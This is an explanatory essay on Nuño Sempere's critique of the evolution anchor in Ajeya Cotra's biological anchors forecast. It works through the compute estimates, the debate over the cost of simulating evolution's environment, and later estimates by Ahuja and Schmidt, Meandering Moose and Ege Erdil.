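# Nuño Sempere's critique of the evolution anchor in Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report

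## How Cotra's 2020 report used evolution to estimate the cost of transformative AI

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a well-known forecast of when AI would transform the world, includes an estimate of all the computation that animal brains have done since the first neurons evolved. In August 2022, the forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the world those animals lived in, which might take far more computation. The objection drew attention because some readers, including Sempere, had taken the estimate as an upper bound on the computation needed to develop transformative AI.

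Cotra wrote the report as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and circulated it as a four-part draft that she said did not represent the organisation's view. It still became influential. In his 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander thought it would probably affect millions of dollars in funding. In a 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he called it the landmark forecast of its kind from the early 2020s.

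The "TAI" in the title stands for transformative AI, software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra had in mind software that would make the economy grow about ten times faster, for instance by automating most of science and engineering. She measured computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. In scientific notation, 1e41 is a 1 followed by 41 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six orders of magnitude are a factor of a million.

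### From a training requirement to a date

Developers train modern AI systems by running a program with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters, on examples or attempts at a task. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the values to improve performance. Cotra treated the computation needed for training as the main bottleneck on progress. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave some of the reasons in a 2022 guide to the report. Many of the methods behind the deep learning boom were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computation to run them on. Training computation had also grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithms had become only 44 times as efficient since 2012.

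Cotra's 2020 report forecasts when transformative AI will arrive by estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. It then estimates the year in which a developer could afford that much computation.

Cotra used three trends to estimate when the required computation would become affordable. She assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the requirement about every two to three years, down to a limit that differs from case to case. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and level off once it had fallen by six orders of magnitude, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. For any given year, the model then gives the probability that the affordable amount of computation exceeds the required amount.

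Cotra had no trend from which to extrapolate the training requirement, since nobody has trained such a model, so she turned to biology. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, and the amount of computation that went into producing it might indicate how much engineers will need. A biological anchor is a quantity taken from biology and used as a guess at the training requirement. Because "producing" a brain can be defined in several ways, Cotra used six anchors and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to be the right guide.

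| Anchor | What it rests on | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | Computation of one human brain from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | A somewhat larger-than-brain network, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | The same network, with feedback after hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
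| Long-horizon neural network | The same network, with feedback after months or years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | Every anchor is too low | Higher than any anchor | 10% |

The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight and mostly determine the result. They start from a model that performs about 1e16 FLOP for each second of experience, ten times Cotra's estimate for the human brain, and has about 3e14 parameters. They differ in their "horizon", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. In the long-horizon case, a formula based on existing systems gives a requirement of roughly 6e14 data points, each a year long (3e7 seconds). Multiplying the FLOP per second, the number of data points and the seconds per data point gives about 2e38 FLOP,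 close to the median in the table. A fairly ordinary extrapolation from neural networks, with pessimistic assumptions about feedback, therefore comes within about three orders of magnitude of the evolution estimate.

For the last row, Cotra had no way to say how much more computation would be needed, so she assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive before 2100.

Together, the weights and trends gave about a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that she also got medians of 2040 with aggressive assumptions and 2090 with conservative ones.

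### How the estimate reaches 1e41

The evolution anchor is the product of a length of time and a rate of computation.

Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dated the first nervous systems to the point where animals split from the other complex-celled organisms, around 600 million years ago. In seconds that is roughly 1e16. (The exact product is nearer 2e16, but a factor of two hardly matters here.)

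Cotra estimated the rate from the number of animals alive at a typical moment and the computation each one does per second. She used nematodes, which are tiny worms, as her model animal. One published estimate of their number is 1e20 to 1e22, and she used 1e21. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, and she assumed each worm performs 1e4 FLOP/s. The whole population then performs 1e21 × 1e4 = 1e25 FLOP per second, or 1e41 FLOP over 1e16 seconds.

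Cotra used nematodes to represent the ancestors of humans because very small animals contribute about as much to the total computation as very large-brained ones. Seven billion humans at 1e15 FLOP/s each perform 7e24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the nematodes. But humans have been numerous for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time, whereas the population of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed much the same throughout. So the typical ancestor, averaged over the whole period, was small and did very little computing.

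The total is far larger than any computation that engineers have run. By Cotra's account, the most computation-intensive training run of 2019 was that of AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game *StarCraft II*. It took about 1e23 FLOP, which is eighteen orders of magnitude, or a million trillion times, less than the total. At 1e25 FLOP/s, the animal kingdom performs that much computation in a hundredth of a second. Google's later language model PaLM used about 2.5e24 FLOP, according to a 2022 figure from Epoch AI, which is still about seventeen orders of magnitude less than the total.

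Cotra treated 1e41 as a rough estimate. Her probability distribution for how far the requirement might fall from evolution's total had a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, with a longer tail toward lower requirements. She also said she had thought about this hypothesis the least. She thought engineers could improve on evolution, which might have justified moving the whole distribution down, but she left it where it was, partly as what she called an "easy fudge" for computation she might have missed. She named two possible omissions: the precursors of true neurons, and the possibility that simulating the earliest animals' DNA would take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She did not list the world outside the animal, though she discussed the computation needed for training environments elsewhere in the report.

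### The older argument from evolution

The idea that evolution shows AI to be feasible is much older than the report. In the 1970s, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued for it by comparing intelligence to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers later argued that since evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, people can probably produce it too, and before long.

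In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguished two arguments in this reasoning. The looser one is that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so the problem cannot be extremely hard for engineers who can plan ahead. It does not imply that the engineers will use any particular method. The other argument concerns evolutionary algorithms, in which a computer generates many variants of a program, tests them, keeps the best and repeats. It holds that such an algorithm should produce results comparable to nature's if computers become fast enough to match the amount of selection that took place there. Both arguments assume that intelligence was not a freak accident on Earth, and most of the paper deals with whether people can know this, given that any observer must live on a planet where intelligence arose.

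The second argument needs a number, and Shulman and Bostrom worked one out. They took insects as the bulk of the relevant animals: 1e19 of them, each with the 1e5 neurons of a fruit fly, make 1e24 neurons, and they added an order of magnitude for everything else. The cost of simulating a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOP/s, an electrically realistic one about 1.2 million, and a model that divides each neuron into many compartments needs thousands of times more again, while a model that treats groups of neurons together could come in well below the simplest. To run a billion years of this in a single year, they concluded, would take a computer capable of somewhere between 1e31 and 1e44 FLOP/s. (Their inputs as printed give a low end nearer 1e34.)

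These rates have to be converted to totals before they can be compared with Cotra's 1e41 FLOP. A year has about 3e7 seconds, so the range corresponds to a total of between 3e38 and 3e51 FLOP. Cotra's figure is towards the bottom of that range, which makes sense because her compute allowance for each worm is close to what the least compute-intensive way of modelling a neuron would give.

The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 1e16 FLOP/s. Computers had been gaining an order of magnitude every 6.7 years, or about fifteen in a century, and Shulman and Bostrom judged that even a century at that pace would not close the gap. The argument from evolutionary algorithms therefore depended on how much less computation an engineer's search would need than nature's. They saw many inefficiencies an engineer could remove, because natural selection is not directed at intelligence. Much of its power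 goes to other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. They could not say how much computation removing these inefficiencies would save, and wrote that the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

They also stated that their calculation covered only nervous systems and left out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. They wrote that a sceptic might insist that general intelligence would evolve only in a virtual world much like the real one. Simulating such a world would take far more computation than simulating a toy environment, whereas evolution had the real world "for free". If the simulation had to be accurate down to the microscopic physics, the computation required would be hopelessly large. Letting the simulated creatures control robots in the real world would not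 solve the problem, since evolution at that speed might take millions of years.

Shulman and Bostrom disagreed with the sceptic. They thought it unlikely that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that copies nature most closely, and more plausible that engineers would design an artificial one to reward abstract reasoning and problem-solving. That is reasonable, but they did not estimate how much computation such an environment would need. So the gap Sempere pointed to was already in print ten years before his post.

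### A weighted guess and an upper bound

The evolution anchor is one of six estimates in Cotra's forecast and has 10% of the weight. It represents a scenario in which engineers do no better than natural selection and transformative AI requires about 1e41 FLOP with 2020 methods. Cotra doubted that this scenario was correct. If the figure is too low, the error affects the forecast only through that 10% weight.

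Cotra also used the anchor to mark an amount of computation that would very probably be enough. She put the chance that the evolution anchor "or something cheaper" would work at about 90%, and could see a case for 75% but not for anything as low as 50%. Part of her evidence was that AI systems had already made good progress on abilities that natural selection had strongly favoured, such as recognising objects and controlling movement, with a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution used. She also saw obvious ways to use less computation than evolution did. Animal populations are as large as their habitats can support, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and a designed environment could test ability with much less noise than survival in the wild does. Finally, she thought even experts had little basis for confidence that a training run of 1e41 FLOP would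 fail, because it was so far beyond anyone's experience.

Used like this, the anchor only has to be high enough; it does not have to be a likely requirement. Leaving something important out of the calculation therefore matters much more than it would for a guess given a tenth of the weight. Cotra's 90% figure assumes that the developers have "access to the requisite data and environments". It describes what a training run of that size could achieve once the model has a suitable environment to learn in, and does not estimate the computation needed to run that environment.

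The argument lost this condition as it spread. Most people encountered it through Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, who summarized it for lay readers on his blog in 2021 as part of a series arguing that this century could be the most important in history. *Forecasting transformative AI* concentrated on the neural network anchors and turned to evolution late, in reply to people who doubt that any present-day method could match how human brains reason. Karnofsky wrote that whatever is special about brains should turn up again if one could "essentially re-run the whole history of natural selection". He called the analysis "very conservative" and noted that it still gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100. The title of a follow-up post described biological anchors as a way of "bounding, not pinpointing" the date.

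This is probably the most persuasive form of the argument for a sceptical reader, because it only requires accepting that evolution produced intelligence once and that computers will eventually be able to repeat the process. The reader doesn't have to believe that neural networks resemble brains or that current methods will scale.

The 50% probability depends on the affordability trends as well as on the anchor. Cotra started the median evolution requirement at 1e41 FLOP and assumed that algorithmic progress would lower it by five orders of magnitude, to 1e36. She also assumed that a dollar would never buy more than 1e24 FLOP. In 2100, 1% of an American economy growing by 3% a year would be roughly $2 trillion, which would buy about 2e36 FLOP at that price. The probability is near one half because this is only slightly more than the median requirement.

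## Sempere's objection of August 2022

Sempere belongs to the forecasting group Samotsvety and now runs Sentinel, a team that watches for large-scale risks. In 2022 the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which works on forecasting and estimation, supported his research.

On 10 August 2022, Sempere argued in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that Cotra had underestimated the computation evolution used. She had counted the computation needed to simulate neurons, but not the rest of the animals or the complex world they lived in. He did not know how large the error was, but thought it could be many orders of magnitude.

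Sempere acknowledged that the evolution anchor had a weight of only 10% and mattered little to Cotra's own forecast. It mattered more to him because he believed that anyone who literally reran evolution, or used as much computation as evolution did, would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as humans. That made the anchor an unusually strong "outside view", a forecast based on comparison with something that has already happened, without a theory of how people will build AI.

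### From neurons to the world around them

Sempere accepted Cotra's estimate of the computation done by neurons. He had not looked into her assumption that tiny animals do about as much computing in total as the largest-brained ones, but he found it plausible and did not want to dispute it.

Sempere objects that Cotra's total includes only the computation for the brains, when a rerun of evolution would also have to compute the world around them. A neuron's behaviour depends on the signals that reach it, and many of those signals start outside the animal, as light, a smell or contact with another creature. To work out what the neurons do, a computer would therefore have to simulate the environment that produces these stimuli.

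The writer Alexey Guzey, who reviewed the post, agreed that counting only the neurons probably makes the calculation orders of magnitude cheaper. But nobody knows in advance how to make the neurons fire correctly, he said, without doing computation over the whole environment. (Guzey was no admirer of the general method. Guzey, in *Forecasting humans becoming generally intelligent with biological anchors*, parodied it by measuring people's speed at floating-point arithmetic and concluding that they could not become generally intelligent before the year 10,000,000,000,002,022.)

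Guzey's remark helps explain how the omission could happen. Counting the operations in a worm's brain requires knowing roughly how many connections it has and how active they are, but reproducing those operations also requires the inputs. Cotra's calculation counts operations, while the popular argument about rerunning natural selection requires reproducing them.

Sempere gave the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that learned to play the board game Go. A computer training AlphaGo has to run the program's neural network and also keep track of the board. This illustrates well why a learner needs an environment, but updating a 19-by-19 board takes far less computation than running the network. The example therefore doesn't show whether simulating evolution's environment would take a lot of computation.

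### How large a world?

Sempere did not claim to know how much computing power it would take to simulate the environment, so he gave a range. The low end was *Minecraft*, a video game in which players dig and build in a world of blocks. He took it to need roughly 500 GFLOP/s (billion FLOP per second), because the recommended hardware is a processor that performs about 38 GFLOP/s and a graphics card that performs about 467. The high end was an Earth-sized planet with a complex atmosphere, which he thought might need vastly more power than current supercomputers have. For comparison, he cited a £1.2 billion weather-forecasting computer that runs at 60 petaFLOPS, or 6e16 FLOP/s. He noted that simulating everything below the atmosphere would take additional computation, and that he didn't know how fine a grid such computers use.

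Sempere suggested that a research group such as Epoch AI or AI Impacts could narrow this down by working out the least detailed world in which we would expect natural selection to produce intelligent life, and how much computation it would take to simulate that world. He thought this might be "a neat research project", but was not sure it would change any estimates besides his own.

### What the environment would have to cost

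Simulating a planet might well be beyond any current supercomputer and still make no difference to Cotra's figure. The brains in her calculation already perform 1e25 FLOP/s, as much as 170 million of those weather computers. Simulating the environment matters only if it takes about as much computation as the brains do.

The table compares some possible environments with the brains. Each total is the rate multiplied by Cotra's 1e16 seconds of evolution.

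| Environment | Rate (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) | Compared with the brains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One *Minecraft* world | 5e11 | 5e27 | 1 part in 20 trillion |
| One 60-petaFLOPS weather computer | 6e16 | 6e32 | 1 part in 170 million |
| A world that costs as much as the brains | 1e25 | 1e41 | Equal |
| A *Minecraft* world for each of 1e21 nematodes | 5e32 | 5e48 | 50 million times as much |

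The computation needed for a single *Minecraft* world is negligible, as Sempere pointed out in a footnote. A single weather computer running for all of evolutionary history would also add a negligible amount. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) reviewed criticisms of the anchor in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. They got the same 5e27 FLOP for *Minecraft* and left the anchor at 1e41 FLOP.

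For the weather, they assumed a slower machine, the Earth Simulator, and got 4e29 FLOP. Even this is too high for the atmosphere alone, because they counted the machine as running for the full billion years, and a computer can simulate a day in much less than a day. By their figures, the Earth Simulator needed about 25 minutes and 4e16 FLOP to simulate one day of the global atmosphere. At that rate, all of evolutionary history would take about 5e27 FLOP, the same as for *Minecraft*.

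A weather model has no animals in it, and its grid is far too coarse to represent what a worm senses. If the grid cells become ten times smaller in each direction, there are a thousand times as many of them, and the time steps usually have to become ten times shorter too, so the computation rises by a factor of about 10,000. Starting from the Earth Simulator's atmosphere, a grid about 2,000 times finer would take as much computation as all the brains. Another tenfold refinement would make the environment take 10,000 times as much computation as the brains. Sempere's objection could therefore be negligible or very serious, depending on how much detail the environment needs.

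The number of copies matters just as much. Running a separate *Minecraft* world for every nematode would take 5e48 FLOP. Most of that is probably unnecessary, since over 90% of the game's computing requirement is for the graphics card, which renders images that nematodes don't need. Without the graphics card, the total is still about 4e47 FLOP, roughly four million times Cotra's figure.

These totals are so large because Cotra allowed each worm's brain only 1e4 FLOP/s. The environment dominates the total unless each worm's share of it needs equally little computation. About 50 million worms would have to share one *Minecraft* world, graphics included, before their brains needed as much computation as the world did.

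Misha Yagudin, another reviewer of the post, suggested judging such numbers by their size relative to the baseline. An environment that adds 10% is within the model's precision, he said, but one that needs as much computation as the brains is "concerning". Ten times as much would be a mistake, and 1e10 times as much "a disaster". According to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, Yagudin forecasts with the same group as Sempere and runs a research organisation, Arb Research.

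On this scale, one *Minecraft* world is harmless, and a world for each worm is much worse than a mistake, though short of a disaster. The lower part of the scale seems too strict for this anchor. Cotra's probability distribution had a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, so doubling the estimate would make little difference and a tenfold increase would be modest. An increase of nearly eight orders of magnitude would be large even relative to that spread.

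Sempere broadly agreed with Yagudin's comments and conceded that his own range, from *Minecraft* to a simulation of the whole Earth, was "overly broad".

### Did Cotra mean a simulation?

Yagudin also doubted that Cotra was talking about simulating evolution at all. Cotra's hypothesis that engineers will do about as well as natural selection could simply be a comparison between two ways of producing intelligence.

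Cotra's wording supports both readings. She wrote that the hypothesis assumes human designs save very little computation compared to "a baseline of simulating natural selection" from a primitive starting point, such as a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. This sounds like a rerun of evolution. But she counted only the computation inside brains, and used the result as a guess at the computation needed to train a model.

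It makes sense to leave the environment out if the anchor compares brain computation with model computation, since neither includes the surrounding world. Epoch AI explained the anchors this way, as using the computation that "trained" the brain to estimate what it would take to train transformative AI. People count the computation for language models similarly, including the operations the model performs on its training text but not whatever it took for humans to live their lives and write that text.

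Ahuja and Schmidt made a related distinction between what evolution took to produce human-level intelligence and what people would need to simulate something similar with modern technology. They observed that the critics had not made this distinction explicit. It affects the size of the correction because nobody had to compute the physical world in which evolution happened.

Developers might still need a lot of computation to simulate the environment. If a model can learn what it needs only in such a simulation, any estimate that covers the model alone will be too low. But this is a claim about how future AI systems will learn, and the fact that animals evolved in a complicated world does not establish it. The claim would also apply to Cotra's neural network anchors.

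Sempere's objection weakens the upper-bound use more, because that use depends on a computer being able to repeat what evolution did. That requires a world for the animals to live in. If simulating that world takes most of the computation, 1e41 FLOP is not enough to repeat evolution, and the argument no longer supports it as an upper bound. The objection applies most directly to Karnofsky's version of the argument, and less to Cotra's, because she assumed that developers would already have suitable environments.

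Even with the environment included, 1e41 FLOP might still be enough. Yagudin expected AI to need less computation than evolution, and if the difference is large, it could cover simulating a fairly elaborate environment. Someone who thinks engineers can do much better than natural selection therefore has little reason to give up the bound. But that person is now relying on a judgement about engineers, and the original argument appealed to sceptics because it seemed not to need one.

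### How much Sempere thought readers should update

Although the error might be many orders of magnitude, Sempere suggested only fairly small changes to readers' views. He thought they should give somewhat more probability to late dates in their AI timelines. He also thought they should have slightly less confidence in Karnofsky's "most important century" argument, which depends heavily on artificial general intelligence arriving this century. Finally, he thought they should be slightly more favourable to the Patient Philanthropy Project, which aims to save money for future giving and makes most sense if such AI is not coming soon.

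Sempere estimated these updates at between 0.1% and 10%. The low figure was for people who track their timelines in a spreadsheet and don't much care about the evolution anchor, but want to avoid confirmation bias. The high figure was for people who moved all of the anchor's weight to much later dates and also greatly preferred Cotra's estimate to those of Joseph Carlsmith and Tom Davidson, two other researchers at Open Philanthropy. Anyone who had relied mainly on the evolution anchor could update much more.

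Sempere also suggested a "meta update" about whether people find arguments for short timelines more often than arguments for long ones, and about how closely anyone had scrutinised Open Philanthropy's reports. He had not thought much about how large this update should be.

The evolution anchor's 10% weight limits how much the objection can lower Cotra's own forecast. The anchor alone gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100, so it contributed about five percentage points to the combined forecast. If simulating the environment took so much computation that the anchor gave no chance by 2100, the combined probability for that date would fall from almost 80% to about 75%. The probability for 2052 would fall by less, since the anchor contributes less by that date.

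The effect on someone who relied on the evolution anchor alone could be far greater. If the environment raised the whole requirement tenfold, the 50% chance by 2100 would fall only to about 42%. If it raised the requirement by a factor of 50 million, as a *Minecraft* world for every nematode would, the chance would fall below 10%. Both figures assume that Cotra's distribution is roughly a bell curve, and that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for the environment as fast as it reduces the compute needed for the model.

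## Attempts to estimate the cost of the environment

Cotra had considered the computation needed for training environments before Sempere wrote about it. In a part of her report on whether data or environments might slow progress, she noted that all her anchors assume that running the model takes far more computation than running the environment it learns in. Her formula for the neural network anchors has no term for the environment.

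Cotra thought a model that works only with text, code, images, audio or video would clearly need most of the computation, since supplying the data takes very little. She also thought some abstract mathematical environments might take little computation to run and still be rich enough to produce very intelligent agents. She was less sure about a model that has to learn by trial and error in a simulated world with complex physics or other creatures, but she still expected the model to need most of the computation. Her evidence came from video games, where, as she understood it, running an AI player took roughly as much computation as running the game. She argued that the players were still far from perfect, so larger ones could keep improving in the same games. If a world needed several intelligent agents, they could all be copies of the same model.

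Even if simulating the environment took as much compute as running the brains, the total would only double. But the evidence from games concerns fairly large networks, and every modern game needs far more than the 1e4 FLOP/s of a nematode's brain.

A commenter on Sempere's post similarly wrote that the assumption seemed reasonable for the anchors based on training much like today's, but was much harder to justify for evolution. Someone else replied that the evolution anchor might just mean an AI playing fairly simple games for an extremely long time. That reading would almost entirely answer the objection. Cotra's neural network model performs 1e16 FLOP per second of experience, so 1e41 FLOP would give it 1e25 seconds, or about 300 million billion years. Running a *Minecraft* world for it throughout would add 0.005% to the total computation. The two commenters agreed that both readings were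 plausible.

Sempere accepted that Cotra had discussed the issue, but he didn't find her passages very confident. He thought that was fine in a report that was already long, but the use of the evolution anchor as an actual upper bound still bothered him. His objection seems fair, because a bound needs more support than "likely".

### A graphics card for every plot of land

In the longest reply in the comments, a commenter argued that a detailed world would fit within Cotra's figure. If the brains take 1e25 FLOP/s, the commenter considered another 4e24 FLOP/s for the environment negligible. The Earth's surface is about 5e14 square metres, so each square metre would get roughly 1e10 FLOP/s. A plot of 10 by 10 metres would get about 1e12 FLOP/s, which the commenter took to be the speed of a high-end graphics card.

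The commenter thought this was probably enough and would certainly allow a very detailed physics simulation. Developers could also save computation by using a planet a tenth the size of Earth with more habitable land, or by simulating places in detail only when animals were present. If that still fell short, adding three orders of magnitude would hardly change Cotra's forecast, because her error bars were so wide.

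Dividing the same computation among 1e21 nematodes gives each only 4,000 FLOP/s, which the commenter rounded up to 10,000. Giving each worm the equivalent of a modest graphics card, 1e11 FLOP/s, would take seven more orders of magnitude, or about 1e48 FLOP over evolutionary history. But ten billion human-sized creatures could have about 4e14 FLOP/s each, which the commenter considered enough for nearly photorealistic graphics.

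The commenter didn't think the worms mattered much and preferred the calculation for human-sized creatures. But worms are the typical ancestors in Cotra's estimate, so a simulation that neglects their surroundings no longer reruns the process she counted. At her population figure, each plot would hold about 200 million of them. If the simulation divides the top ten centimetres of soil into cubes a millimetre across, about the length of a *C. elegans*, each cube gets around 80 FLOP per second to model the movement of water, chemicals, bacteria and everything else a worm might sense. One graphics card per plot could therefore simulate an environment as detailed as a good video game's for large animals, but only a very crude one for nematodes.

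Sempere thought these numbers were a good starting point but did not know whether to take them literally. Animals and objects move from one plot to the next, so the computers would have to constantly exchange information. He wondered whether the world could instead be a series of separate rooms. He accepted that developers could simulate empty areas in less detail, but worried about keeping the world consistent and about the extra memory this would take.

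The commenter agreed that the simulation would take a huge amount of time to run, but regarded it as a thought experiment about whether a computation of that size would work. Sempere replied that in that case the amount of computation no longer predicts a date, because people also need to know whether they can use that much computation for the simulation. The commenter conceded that delays in passing information might make the run last at least dozens of years.

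The claim that enough computation by 2100 would allow people to repeat evolution by 2100 may be optimistic. A simulation that updates its neurons a thousand times per simulated second has to take 1e19 sequential steps to cover 1e16 seconds. At a billion steps per second, the run would last about 300 years, however many processors shared the work. This problem would exist even if there were no environment to simulate.

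Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought it unlikely that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, which she took from studies of machine learning, would also apply to simulating environments. The other commenter answered that Cotra's spreadsheet already has a separate setting for progress on each anchor. Shah replied that being able to change the rate doesn't make the original one right.

His point could invalidate the whole calculation. Running an environment at 4e24 FLOP/s for all of evolutionary history would take 4e40 FLOP, which is less than half of what the brains need. But Cotra expected algorithmic progress to lower the rest of the requirement to 1e36 FLOP. If the environment still took 4e40 FLOP by then, it would need 40,000 times as much computation as everything else, far more than would be affordable in 2100 under her assumptions. To take no more than 1e36 FLOP, the environment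 would have to run on 1e20 FLOP/s, or 2e7 FLOP/s per plot.

This is the worst case, because some algorithmic progress also reduces the compute needed to simulate the environment. If a model can learn from less experience, its training run needs less simulated time. Progress that only reduces the compute needed to run each second of the model does not have this effect. Cotra's forecast does not separate the two kinds of progress.

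By the end of the exchange, the person who made the graphics card calculation accepted that it needed closer scrutiny if people were relying heavily on the anchor, and that the environment might add up to six orders of magnitude.

### Can developers avoid simulating nature?

Other commenters doubted that developers would need to simulate nature at all. One of them argued that if training data can replace a complex environment, developers need almost no extra computation to provide the environment. For example, a language model can learn from text by people who have dealt with a forest, without anyone simulating trees. Where data is not enough, the commenter added, people can simulate surroundings and other agents with much less computation than nature used to produce them.

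Sempere didn't disagree, but thought the savings were a matter of degree. For example, training is harder to divide among computers when many agents act on one another and on a shared world.

Another participant pointed out that recorded data cannot respond to what an agent does. An animal can push something and see whether it falls, but a dataset contains the result only if someone recorded it. Covering every action an agent might try would take something like an enormous lookup table. AlphaGo first learned by imitating expert players, but it improved further by playing against itself, and its successor skipped the imitation. The defender of training data answered that this shows an agent needs an environment, but not that the environment has to be rich. Copies of a model can also be difficult opponents for one another, and running a model takes much less compute than training it.

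These replies make it more likely that AI developers will never have to simulate the Earth, but they do less to defend the upper bound. One commenter doubted that AI would need the full complexity of nature, though they noted that the bound relies on something evolution is known to have done once. The bound should therefore include whatever evolution had, such as many species evolving in response to one another, unless there is good reason to think it was irrelevant.

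The same applies to the reply that engineers can do better than natural selection. Cotra also expected them to, and one commenter thought the savings could outweigh the computation needed to simulate the environment. Sempere answered that the report had not estimated the computation evolution used and then adjusted it for human ingenuity. He was right about how Cotra reached 1e41, but she had deliberately left out the savings from better engineering to allow for computation she might have missed. Nobody in the discussion showed that this allowance was large enough.

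One commenter also objected to dividing the problem into neurons and environment. Simple organisms, the commenter wrote, do a lot of computation in cells that aren't neurons and can solve fairly complex problems that way. The division counts all of this as "environment", so people think about the physics of landscapes and forget about immune systems. In *C. elegans*, 302 of about 1,000 cells are neurons. If the other cells took as much computation as neurons do, the total would only about triple. But if a simulation had to reproduce the chemistry inside them, it would take vastly more than the 1e4 FLOP/s that Cotra allowed for each worm.

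### A follow-up project

In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt set out to improve on Sempere's range as part of a mentorship programme connected with Epoch AI. They worked on the project for about ten hours a week over two months. In March 2024 they posted a summary, labelled as a draft that might not be fully checked.

They first spent about five hours looking at existing simulations, hoping to extrapolate from the computation used in these to the amount needed to simulate the whole history of the Earth. They gave up because evolution involves far more interactions than any existing simulation, and they couldn't tell how quickly the computation would grow with the number of interactions.

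They then spent about fifteen hours on Sempere's own suggestion of finding the least detailed world that might still produce intelligent life. One idea was to include only the detail that human senses can perceive, but this would leave out microorganisms, which have greatly influenced human evolution. A smaller world would need less computation, but it would also have fewer habitats and animals, and so fewer mutations. They considered changing the habitats more often to make up for this, but did not know how often. They also considered skipping long periods in which little happened, but had no reliable way to tell which periods mattered for intelligence.

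Ahuja and Schmidt decided that even a successful answer would defeat the purpose of the anchor, which is attractive because it rests on what evolution actually took. A small, simplified world designed to produce intelligence would instead rest on their guesses about what evolution could have done without. They concluded that they could not reliably improve on Sempere's range.

This is a good reason to doubt that any precise estimate would persuade sceptics of the argument. The research can still help someone who wants to know what a designed rerun of evolution would require, since they have to make guesses of this kind. Twenty hours of work by two people is also weak evidence that the problem can't be solved.

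Ahuja and Schmidt described their weather estimate, 4e29 FLOP, as based on current atmospheric simulation, but it relies on Japan's Earth Simulator, a computer from 2002. The weather computer Sempere mentioned is about 1,500 times faster, though using it instead makes no difference to the anchor.

### Counting atoms and counting energy

Two other estimates start from the whole Earth instead of adding an environment to Cotra's brains. They differ by fifteen orders of magnitude.

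The higher estimate comes from a blogger called Meandering Moose, who argued in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* that neurons have no special place in evolution. Counting the brain's computation makes sense for a person's lifetime, because the brain is what improves, but over evolutionary history the DNA that specifies the brain improves instead. An animal's thoughts affect its DNA's success only by helping it survive and reproduce, as do its heart, its digestion and the world around it. On this view, a count of evolution's computation has to include all of them, and because DNA is a molecule, Meandering Moose chose to simulate molecules.

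The calculation assumes 1e28 atoms per person, 1e10 people, and a factor of 1e6 for other life and the environment, which gives 1e44 atoms. At one FLOP per atom per second for 1e16 seconds, the total is 1e60 FLOP. The post gives 1e40 atoms and 1e70 FLOP, which do not follow from its inputs. Ahuja and Schmidt use the corrected total.

Even 1e60 is much too low for a simulation of this kind. Molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about 1e-15 seconds, so each atom would need far more than one operation per second, as Meandering Moose acknowledged. The factor of 1e6 is also a guess, and the oceans alone contain more than 1e47 atoms. However, there is no evidence that evolving intelligence requires simulating every atom. The figure is safe as an upper bound but too high to help predict when AI will arrive. Meandering Moose did not expect developers to need nearly that much computation,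 since they can learn from human brains, and mainly concluded that people should be less certain about timelines.

Ege Erdil, in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, used energy to estimate an upper limit on how much computation life on Earth could have done. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin, so a warmer computer needs more energy per bit. Ahuja and Schmidt set out the steps as follows.

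| Step | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Energy the Earth receives and radiates in a year | 4e24 joules |
| Least energy to erase one bit at 3 kelvin | 3e-23 joules |
| Most bits erased in a year | 1e47 |
| Reduction because one FLOP takes many erasures | 2–3 orders of magnitude |
| Reduction because real systems are less efficient than the limit | 4–5 orders of magnitude |
| Reduction because most of the energy does not go into evolution | 2–3 orders of magnitude |
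| Reduction because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin | 2 orders of magnitude |
| Computation in a year | About 1e36 FLOP |
| Computation in a billion years | About 1e45 FLOP |

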